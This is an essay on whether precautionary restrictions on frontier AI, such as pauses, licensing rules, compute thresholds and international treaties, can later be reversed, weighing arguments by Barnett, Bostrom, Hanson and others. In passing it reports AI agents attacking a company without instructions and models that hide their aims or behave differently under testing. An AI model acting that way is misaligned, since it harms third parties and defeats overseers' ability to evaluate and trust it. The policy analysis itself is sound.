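# Whether precautionary restrictions on frontier AI can be reversed once imposed

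## What it means for a restriction on AI to be reversible

People who want to restrict advanced AI before anyone has proved it dangerous often argue that a government can loosen rules that prove too strict, having lost some time, while rules that are too weak may lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The argument needs both claims to be true. The first depends on how legislatures, industries and voters behave, and it may be wrong.

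There is a fairly concrete case that some steps towards an AI catastrophe would be almost impossible to reverse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rated fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judged five of them almost impossible to reverse. These five include training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing it to the public. The ratings are his own judgement, but the reason for these two is easy to follow. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and no one has a method for proving to a rival government that every copy is gone.

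The half about caution has less support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a worldwide halt that might last decades. (Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) They answer the objection that decades is too long by saying that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the world should prepare for a long halt, and that leaders could still settle for a shorter one. This assumes that leaders could end the halt early easily enough once they wanted to.

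### The forms a restriction can take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs (the long computations that fix a model's internal settings) that produce them. A restriction on frontier AI is precautionary when it takes effect before anyone has shown that the feared harm occurs. Such restrictions take several forms, and whether one can be reversed depends a good deal on who has the power to end it.

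The lightest restriction is a pause that a company imposes on itself, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a version from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a leading developer would stop improving its best models and devote all its computing power to serving customers. A company that declares such a pause on its own can end it the next day.

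Under a licensing rule, a developer needs official permission first. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would fast-track small systems and monitor frontier models for signs of danger, and might test whether a model can hack computers or spread copies of itself. The effect of a licensing rule depends heavily on what happens when the agency does not answer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an international agency review mid-sized training runs. A run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within thirty days. But the agency may extend its review any number of times, and a state that thinks the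 delay excessive can only appeal to the agency's own director or council. Officials could therefore ban these runs in practice by repeatedly extending reviews, without anyone voting for a ban.

A computing threshold forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed an early worldwide threshold. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP and would require official approval from 10²² upward. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so their limit would forbid a training run that had already been completed when they wrote. Governments can loosen a threshold gradually by raising the number, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes winding down an AI agreement as a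 series of such increases. A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive over time if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which means the best permitted model would keep improving, so they would restrict research as well.

A moratorium is a pause that rests on a formal rule or agreement, with or without an end date. In 2011, for example, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power. A 2026 American order on AI came close to a moratorium in its effect. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and the company then had to disable both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos. However, that order concerned the use of finished models rather than the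 training of new ones.

An international prohibition is at the far end of the range. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans large training runs worldwide, tracks AI chips and prohibits research towards superintelligence. Governments that distrust one another would have to agree that the danger had passed before they could end such a regime in an orderly way.

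### Formal and practical reversibility

A restriction is formally reversible if there is a legal way to repeal it or let it lapse. It is practically reversible if, once the reason for it is gone, the people in charge would lift it and the lost capacity would return. The asymmetry argument depends on practical reversibility, but it often seems plausible because almost every law is formally reversible.

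The draft treaty lets a state withdraw, but not with the means of doing what the treaty forbids. It has unlimited duration, and any state may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control. During those twelve months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it, by sabotage or military force as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

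The drafters intended this, and for an agreement that must stop every country at once it makes sense. They made things much looser for the members acting together: on a proposal from the agency's technical staff, a majority of a fifteen-seat council can change the computing thresholds. Whether one calls the restriction reversible therefore depends on whether one has a single state in mind or the whole group. (There is also an emergency route, by which the agency's director can change the thresholds at once for thirty days. It applies where inaction poses a security risk, and it is hard to see anyone using it to relax a limit.)

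The law can also permit something that hardly ever happens. According to Astral Codex Ten, building housing in San Francisco is legal, but regulators almost never approve it. A legislature then has nothing obvious to repeal, because the restriction consists of thousands of separate refusals.

Hardware might be able to guarantee the formal side of reversibility. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that enforce rules on their own use, considers a ratchet under which the rules can only become more permissive. Regulators might begin by banning every computation above a moderate threshold and then add exceptions over the years. The paper concedes that this is often unreasonable, since regulators who learned of a new danger could not tighten the rules in response. The ratchet also does not require anyone to remove restrictions,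 so the original ban stays in force if regulators never add the exceptions.

### What lifting a restriction may fail to restore

Ending a restriction on AI may not restore legal permission, the industry and its skills, public acceptance, or the benefits that people went without in the meantime. It can restore some of these without restoring the others.

Suppose a government stops issuing licences for frontier training for two years because it fears that the next generation of models will help amateurs make pathogens. The other leading countries do the same, so none of them overtakes it. After eighteen months scientists find a reliable defence, the government agrees that the danger has passed, and the freeze expires on schedule.

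The legal permission should return, since the rule had an end date. But during the freeze, two provinces passed their own bans, and the ministry drafted a new application form that requires developers to prove a model harmless. No developer knows how to do that, so nobody gets a licence, even though anyone may now apply.

The industry's engineers have taken other jobs, and its half-built data centres have gone to other tenants. The few people who knew how to keep a months-long training run from failing are out of practice. AI also has a complication that a closed power station does not, because chips and, to some extent, methods keep improving during a freeze. This unused capacity, known in the field as a compute overhang, could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the main objections to a simple six-month pause, because gradual progress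 lets people find the faults in weaker systems first. The ministry may therefore have a respectable reason to extend the freeze, either because skills are returning too slowly or because raw capability is returning alarmingly fast.

Public acceptance is harder to predict. Two years of official warnings would teach people who had no opinion about AI that their government thought it might kill them, while the discovery of a laboratory defence would get only a day or two of coverage. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the question of when to lift one would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Her prediction was untested because there had been no AI moratorium. Still, the minister responsible might hesitate to lift the restriction. She would be blamed if she signed the first new licence and something went wrong,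 but nobody would blame her for a cure that was never developed because the restriction stayed in place.

Lifting a two-year freeze cannot restore the benefits that AI would have brought during those years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to treating the world without superintelligence as a "risk-free baseline", since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 124 million over two years. The deaths attributable to the freeze are only those that AI-assisted medicine would have prevented by arriving two years sooner, and that number could be tiny or enormous, depending on what the medicine turns out to do. Defenders of the asymmetry argument can accept all of this, because they need only hold that a bounded loss is better than an unbounded one, but they cannot claim that the freeze was fully reversible.

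### Two opposite failures

In the invented case, the danger was that the freeze would outlast the reason for it, but it could just as easily have ended before it had served its purpose. Bostrom includes both failures in a list of fourteen ways that a pause, or the push for one, might do harm. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Another is that a pause comes so early that people conclude it was pointless and then refuse a later one that would have helped.

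If other countries don't join the freeze, collapse becomes the more likely outcome. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adopts the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving race, but on either of them the rival would catch up long before a two-year freeze ended. The government might, for example, give up in month twelve, with the defence against pathogens still six months away, and its companies would rush to use all the computing power that had accumulated.

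Finke makes a parallel distinction for treaties. Parties may leave an agreement because it has achieved its purpose, or one of them may want to leave although it has not. Designers should make the first more likely and the second less likely, but the same device can hinder both kinds of exit. A rule that a departing state must disable its chips protects an agreement from early collapse, but it also traps members in an agreement that has outlived its purpose. A short expiry date makes it easier to end an outdated agreement but increases the risk of early collapse. An exit condition, a stated test that the parties must meet before they lift the restriction, is one attempt to avoid this trade-off.

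### Three positions

Opinion falls into roughly three camps. The first holds that governments can lift restrictions when the evidence changes, so excessive caution causes some delay and little other harm. The second expects temporary restrictions on AI to become permanent, because fear and vested interests will keep them in place after the reason for them has gone. The third expects restrictions not to last, because the technology is too valuable to forgo and will eventually become so cheap that governments can't police it.

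One person can hold more than one of these views. Most participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause would have to be temporary because, according to Astral Codex Ten, methods and hardware keep improving and someone will eventually be able to train a powerful model on a laptop. Yet when Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, considered whether regulation could hold AI back for decades, he answered no based on his own model of the technology and "maybe" based on the general record of governments, which have stopped a surprising number of things merely by making them tiresome to do. The answer may also depend on the form of the restriction. A national licensing regime could last forty years even if an international prohibition collapsed after two.

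The camps disagree mostly about facts, some of which can be studied historically. Past cases could help show whether legislatures repeal precautionary rules once the feared harm fails to appear or only when a powerful interest demands it, and whether an industry can build again after a decade without orders. The second camp's argument depends on public fear persisting without new accidents, and the third's depends on bans giving way when a state or company stands to gain enormously by breaking them. Even if the first camp is right that governments can lift restrictions, it still has to show that the delay did little harm.

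## The case that too much caution can be corrected later

People who see excessive caution as a recoverable mistake can draw on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argues that humanity loses an enormous amount for every year it delays advanced technology and the settlement of space, but that a utilitarian should still care far more about safety than about speed.

### Why a utilitarian would accept a very long delay

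Bostrom started by estimating the number of lives at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He used an estimate that a mature civilization could run 10⁴² operations per second with the power of each star, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at any time, so a century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that anyone could live in a computer, he also calculated the loss with ten billion biological humans around each star, and it was still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

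On this argument, reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or forever loses most of its potential, matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no policy is likely to speed up or hold back technology by more than years or decades. Suppose that the stars stay usable for a billion years and that people would make equally good use of every year. A delay of ten million years would then forfeit one percent of the total, as would one extra percentage point of existential risk. (If success was already uncertain, an extra point of risk forfeits more than one percent of the expected total, so avoiding it justifies a longer delay.) Bostrom valued one percentage point less existential risk at "a delay of over 10 million years". By that standard, a ban on frontier AI that outlives its purpose by fifty years forfeits a negligible share of the future's value.

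The conclusion needs some strong assumptions. It assumes total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of well-being regardless of whose it is, so that later lives fully make up for those of people who die waiting. The future must also count almost as much as the present. Bostrom thinks the conclusion would survive some discounting. He is right that reducing risk would still justify delay, but the justified delay would be much shorter. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, removing one percentage point of risk justifies only about ten years of delay, though a thirty-year halt that removed five points would still be justified. The people who end the wait must also build something as valuable as we would have built. That is hard to believe after ten million years, some thirty times as long as our species has existed, but easy enough to believe after a few decades.

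This reasoning does not cover a permanent restriction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. By that definition, permanently relinquishing superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would be. The difference between delay and permanent loss is easy to miss, partly because writers use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" loosely. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry with the same title as his paper, points out that they often mean the cost of never expanding into space, while the paper was about the cost of expanding late.

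An invented example shows how much the chance of a permanent halt matters. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a halt for safety research would cut this to 10 percent. If the halt is certain to end, a total utilitarian should want it. If there is a chance *s* that it never ends, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × (1 − *s*), which exceeds the 80 percent available today only when *s* is below about 11 percent.

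In this calculation, a halt fails only if it never ends, so one that ends after three hundred years still counts as a success. A total utilitarian can therefore give little weight to historical cases in which a government kept a ban for fifty years, but those cases should worry anyone who cares mostly about people alive today.

### People who are alive now

In 2003 Bostrom discussed a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. If there is even a small chance that people now living could survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, speed matters a great deal to them, because they may die of old age first. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts this view and mostly favours launching superintelligence early, even at a considerable risk of disaster.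 Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this appalling. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider analysis for later, but Häggström thinks this makes things worse, because Bostrom can publish a reckless recommendation and then disown it as a mere calculation. Häggström also complains that the model mostly counts years of well-being and ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible.

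Including future generations in the analysis supports delay only if the delay is temporary, since they lose the most from a permanent ban. Häggström's remaining objection, that Bostrom ignores consent, affects reversibility more directly. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A halt on those terms ends when that majority is ready to end it, so reversing it depends on public fear easing.

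### What the present advocates ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) hold that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty drafted to accompany their book has unlimited duration, and the halt they want could last for generations. But they expect humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once it knows how.

However, their case for a halt can hold even if they are wrong that it will end. If they put the risk of building now at 95 percent in the example above, a halt is worth having even with a nine-in-ten chance that it is never lifted. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent can justify the same treaty only if the halt is very likely to end.

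The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" makes a far smaller demand. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it in July 2026, including, according to Willison, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. Governments could grant the whole request without creating a restriction that would later have to be lifted.

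Anthropic had similarly said in June that it wanted "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Reece, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this hard to take seriously from a company that would keep earning billions in revenue during a pause. If his suspicion is fair, it applies equally to ending a pause, since a company that profits from a freeze on its competitors has a reason to prolong it.

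*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than the letter by asking for a slowdown of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei changed his mind because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposes starting with outside evaluators working inside the companies, then coordinating limits among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Extra time is useful only if people can learn from it, and he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine".

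Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up that November, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". It also gave figures for the pacing, which Häggström (2026) quotes with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The law would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Allowing for six more generations of models before humans lose control, Häggström calculates that Anthropic's wait would add 84 days in all, and he would rather the company stopped.

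Such waiting periods are about as reversible as a restriction can be, because each one expires without anyone having to declare that the danger has passed. But Amodei would let an agency "increase" the 90-day period "substantially", so officials could extend it to years without a vote, much as they could under the draft treaty's extendable reviews.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wishes that Amodei would say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei thinks it would, his objection is about rivals such as China, and a good enough treaty would resolve it. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if it bound everyone.

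### Building a stop button early

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could turn into an indefinite one. David Manheim replied that nobody knows how much time safety research will need, and that it would be foolhardy not to build a stop button just because we might not need it. He also thought nobody could build one after things had started to go wrong.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes what such a button would consist of. Manufacturers would build limits on computation into AI chips, a global registry would track the chips and their buyers, and governments would control production and exports. Diplomats plainly could not put this together in a crisis. The 2026 letter supports Manheim on this point, since its signatories thought the tools were still missing three years after the debate.

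But his argument is about being able to start a halt, which could still be hard to end. Al Ramiah and colleagues intend their button to stop training "temporarily" and want a panel of experts to revise the computing threshold regularly. The revisions they discuss respond to more efficient training methods, though, so the panel would be tightening the restriction by lowering the threshold.

Manheim wants strong limits to remain indefinitely on any system that its developers can't rigorously show to be safe, while experts clear particular kinds of AI as they learn to control them. He compares this to banning nuclear tests but allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power plants. He does not expect anyone to lift the restrictions wholesale, but caution could be corrected one system at a time, provided that some developer can meet the standard of proof. Barnett doubted that anyone could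 do so within decades.

The button may also make restrictions easier to reverse, because an official who can reimpose a halt within days takes a smaller risk in ending one. Without working controls, the decision to lift a ban cannot be reversed, so a cautious minister will put it off.

### Whether pauses end, and what survives them

Barnett also argued that maintaining an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. In a 2023 reply, Zach Stein-Perlman said he thought this extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly rather go without a pause than accept a police state. He added that a pause can be good without being indefinite, and that most of the benefit of advocating a pause does not come from making an indefinite one more likely.

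At least one restriction on AI was short-lived. Fortune reported that access to Anthropic's most powerful models returned within several weeks of the American export-control order against them. But customers were waiting for these models, and fewer people would press to end a ban on training new ones.

The larger problem is that Stein-Perlman's argument shows at most that governments would drop a pause once it required a police state, but the first camp needs a pause to end for the right reason. The argument eases the worry that governments would give up AI permanently. It also suggests, alarmingly, that they may abandon a pause because enforcement has become intolerable, even though the danger is still there.

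Optimists think a pause that ends on time loses nothing essential, because knowledge survives. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technologies people chose not to pursue, gives some evidence that engineers can pick up a design after half a century. China has an experimental molten salt reactor based on one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. It also has a plant, producing power since 2021, that descends from a German reactor of 1967.

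They may not pick up much more than the design. The Chinese molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, while the American one produced 7. The essay also describes how most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which are hard to replace. When antitrust law broke up the Bell System in 1982, the research community at Bell Labs fragmented. AI Impacts expects capital and talent to leave AI in the same way during a long pause, and counts this in favour of a ban because it would slow the search for cheaper training methods. But it would also make AI development harder to resume later.

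AI has an advantage over reactors here because a trained model is a file, which its owners can store and keep using throughout a halt on training. Society would be out of practice at making better models, although stored models that can already do some AI research might help shorten the recovery.

### Whether a long stop would be tolerable

AI Impacts also offers the first camp a fallback argument that a restriction might last very long without doing great harm. It imagines telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear power plant would be built in the United States until 2023, though it admits that this is not quite fair to the dates. American officials had projected in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Nuclear power has instead supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s,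 and the economy kept growing, though probably more slowly than it could have.

AI Impacts directs this argument at people who think a world without advanced AI is doomed. Scott Alexander had estimated that if AI never comes, the chance of death or severe decline within a century is over 50 percent. AI Impacts considers this far too high and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, about 1 in 30 for biological threats and 1 in a million for asteroids. It acknowledges that most of the stops it has studied lasted about fifty years, so they are useful evidence about a pause of a hundred years but weak evidence about one of a thousand.

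This argument answers predictions of doom well, but it is weaker as an estimate of what people lose from a stop, because it compares life under the restriction with the suffering they expected rather than with what they might have had without it. Americans got through the decades without new reactors partly by burning coal and gas, but someone with an incurable disease may have no such substitute for the medicine that AI would have produced.

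The essay also offers some evidence against the view that governments can correct their mistakes. Its examples include research on cooling the climate artificially, the genetic modification of humans, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and in most of them the barriers remain. The clearest loosening came in an emergency, the pandemic, when Russia and China relaxed some of their vaccine rules and ended up with less effective vaccines than the West. AI Impacts calls it "normal" for a regulatory ratchet to slow and then stop a frightening technology. Anyone who promises that governments will loosen AI rules that prove too strict has to explain why AI would be different.

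## The case that temporary restrictions become permanent

Matthew Barnett made the most detailed argument for the second camp in the 2023 debate. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and focused on the danger that a pause would not stay brief.

### What Barnett predicted

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed, predictable end, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per hour of human-equivalent thinking.

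Barnett saw three ways restrictions could become permanent. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law because they feared AI as people now fear human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or they could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply, which he thought partly explained why American nuclear power capacity has been flat since 1990. People who were not worried about AI catastrophe might help keep any of these restrictions in place for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs. Barnett was sympathetic to requiring licences to deploy powerful systems, although such a rule could itself become a ban. He said much would depend on the details.

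Only the German route involves a temporary restriction that becomes lasting. Lawmakers who pass an open-ended ban intend it to last, and a licensing rule usually has no end date. So part of Barnett's 10 to 50 percent has nothing to do with whether governments keep their promises to lift a pause. His figure is the chance that society will both impose a long pause and keep it, not the chance that a pause will drag on once it has begun. When a reader took him to be saying that a short pause would very likely become indefinite, Barnett answered that he had claimed only that this was somewhat plausible.

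Barnett's range is not comparable with the 11 percent limit in the total utilitarian's calculation. That limit concerned halts that never end, but Barnett's ten-year mark means that he counts a pause that overruns by twelve years as indefinite. He also discussed a pause so long that nobody ever builds advanced AI, but he did not find the scenarios he described particularly plausible.

### Why extension might be the default

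Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default because he knew of no way to prove a new AI system safe. Many safety researchers worry most about a system that hides its aims even when people examine it closely. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, he did not think developers could prove a system safe in six months, and he doubted they could in decades. He also expected that many people would consider the research unfinished at any given time, so a government would have to end a pause against their wishes.

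This argument is much weaker if the standard is lower than proof. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, without proof that they are harmless. Bostrom models a planner who has only crude tests, which usually can't tell a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent one. The planner still typically launches the system within a year or two, unless it starts out very dangerous. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested, so officials would have some reason to distrust a good result. Advocates of a halt also tend to ask for something close to proof. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last until development "can proceed without these risks", which they say include human extinction.

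Barnett's other reason was that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the compute overhang grows, and with it the likely jump in ability when training resumes. Better methods alone could account for much of this growth. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a given amount of computation would achieve what took nine times as much two years earlier, and 243 times as much five years earlier. An official who was nervous about lifting the pause in its second year would have far more reason to be nervous in its fifth. Barnett thought society might respond by extending the pause repeatedly, or by lifting it so slowly that the effect was much the same.

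A government could shrink the overhang by also freezing research and chip production, but it would then need a bigger enforcement agency and would disperse more of the industry's skilled workers. It could also release the capacity in stages by raising a computing threshold a little every year. A published schedule would give the restriction a predictable end, which Barnett's indefinite pause lacks. The overhang is a good reason to lift a restriction gradually, but it is a reason to keep one in place only if officials think they couldn't stop partway through lifting it.

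### Endless postponement

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong, and only the last is directly about permanence. Several involve AI development moving into covert programmes, to less cooperative states, or to the military under a national security exemption. Others could make a pause harder to end. A recession might leave people gloomier and more willing to fight over existing resources. Campaigning might polarize opinion so badly that legislatures could no longer pass nuanced safety rules, which ending a pause would probably require. One commenter dismissed most of the list as straw men and said a pause in 2026 was unlikely to come too early.

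Bostrom explains in a footnote how a pause could continue without anyone deciding to make it permanent. People often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, a habit known as hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this. A government might similarly agree in January to lift a freeze in December. When December comes, the danger feels close and the benefits still seem far off, so it moves the date back a year. It may do this several times, each time sincerely intending to lift the freeze on the new date.

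A temporary restriction can also become permanent when everyone involved is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always in late middle age and good health. They can wait twenty years for safer AI and still expect to benefit from it, so they do. By then others of the same age and health have taken over, and these successors can wait too. Old and sick people, who have the most to gain from an early launch, never get to decide.

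It is less clear that the pause would last forever. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as that year's research reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the decision-maker's own risk of dying that year. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about nine years for an average person with forty years to live. It is about twenty-four years for a committee renewed so that its members always have a 0.5 percent chance of dying in the coming year. Renewing the committee therefore adds about fifteen years, but the pause still ends. It might not end if every committee expected great progress from the next year's research and never got it.

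Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination. He worries more about cases where a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. The treaty drafted to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book would give its agency considerable discretion of this kind through extendable reviews.

### Which pauses are most likely to last

Bostrom ranks pauses by their risk of becoming permanent, largely according to how much competition remains. He sees the least risk when a leading developer slows down on its own and uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends when a rival catches up, unless the evidence of danger is clear enough to persuade the rival to stop too. However, leads are now a few months, so the pause would be short.

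A government moratorium can last longer and is more likely to outlast its purpose. Bostrom thinks officials are more likely to end a moratorium if they imposed it for practical reasons than if it resulted from a mass movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. This is a problem for campaigners, because a movement that can win a moratorium may also be able to prevent its repeal. Bostrom thinks letting developers proceed once they meet safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible standards precisely enough.

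Bostrom sees the greatest risk in an international prohibition, since a tightly enforced one would leave nowhere for AI development to continue. Rivals could not force an end to the pause by pulling ahead. Voters would also find it harder to see what they were missing, because they could not compare their own country with one that had kept going. He is more comfortable with a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

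This ranking covers only what happens after a pause is in place. A worldwide prohibition is also the hardest to bring about, so it may not be the most likely source of a permanent ban. A national moratorium that is easier to pass and fairly hard to repeal could be a greater danger, at least to the country that passes it.

### Agencies that widen their scope

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that calling AI regulation a "pause" is misleading. He saw little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI soon, so rules that lasted as long as regulators expressed concern could last a very long time. He also expected the rules to spread. He estimated that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has been falling about tenfold a year, so a regulator who wanted to keep control of systems with a given level of ability would have to watch more companies and countries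 every year, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. There is no clear line between AI and other software. Agencies often widen their scope even when technology and public opinion stay the same, and Hanson saw a real risk that an AI agency would end up covering most of computing.

A restriction of that size would be hard to reverse because thousands of firms would have arranged their work around it. But an agency that interfered with everyone's computers would have far more opponents than one that supervised a few AI companies, and some of those opponents would press for repeal.

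The agency could avoid some of the spread by regulating only the most powerful systems of the day and no longer supervising a given level of ability once the frontier had moved on. Hanson accepts that this could work in some circumstances, but not if the rules themselves hold the frontier back, because more and more developers would then reach the limit and come under the agency's control. A fixed cap on training holds the frontier back, so his objection applies to most proposals for a long pause.

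Hanson adds that people mostly learn to control things by practising on examples, so a ban on powerful AI would slow the research that could justify lifting it. One reader replied that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes, which companies could avoid by applying existing safety methods more carefully. If that reader is right, a pause could help without any new discovery, and regulators could lift it once companies had done that work.

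### Whether a long pause needs a world government

Barnett also held that a long pause would require something like a world government, so it is surprising that he thought such a pause fairly likely. He compared AI to tax havens. Governments share an interest in keeping taxes on capital high, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their money, and repeated international efforts have not eliminated the havens. A country that defected from an AI pause would stand to gain much more. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) similarly argues that complying governments could not enforce a moratorium on a sufficiently large and powerful state.

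Barnett's two claims are compatible mainly because they concern different lengths of time. He thought a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, but his estimate covers any pause that overruns by more than ten years. As long as only a few companies in a few countries can train the largest models, an agreement among those countries might be enough to sustain a pause. As training becomes cheaper, the agreement either fails or needs much harsher enforcement. On this reading, Barnett gives a fair reason to expect that a pause might overrun by a decade or two, but little reason to expect a permanent one.

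The claims are also compatible if a world government is not so unlikely. When Zach Stein-Perlman called global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian governments ruled some of the most influential countries of the last century. Those are examples of national governments, however, and Hanson, who also thinks AI regulation would amount to world government, observes that existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge.

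One of Barnett's readers thought that strong norms, treaties and hardware controls could together hold AI back for two hundred years without a police state. Barnett agreed that a taboo might last for many decades but thought this improbable, because the potential gains from AI are much larger than those from human cloning, few people are disgusted by chatbots, and the chips that train AI have other uses, such as video games, that nobody wants to ban. These points are sensible, but they also make it less likely that governments will ban AI as they banned cloning, which was one of the ways he thought a pause could become indefinite.

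Barnett said that because a long pause would need a world government, it would be either infeasible or very harmful, and that either conclusion counts against campaigning for a pause. But the less feasible a long pause is, the less reason there is to fear its harms, so the two objections can't both apply in full. A commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly doubted that permanent relinquishment was very likely, because even a totalitarian regime that suppressed superintelligence would probably collapse before too long.

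Barnett suggests that the distrust and corruption caused by harsh enforcement of an AI pause might persist after development resumed. Decades after reunification, East Germans remain more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, which he takes as a sign of how long a regime's effects can last.

### What has happened since 2023

Barnett based his estimate on judgement. He named moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, and others that became bans, such as those on human cloning. But he did not systematically count how often each outcome occurs, and almost nothing that happens could refute a range as wide as 10 to 50 percent. The estimate also could not have been confirmed by 2026, because a pause has to overrun by more than ten years to qualify.

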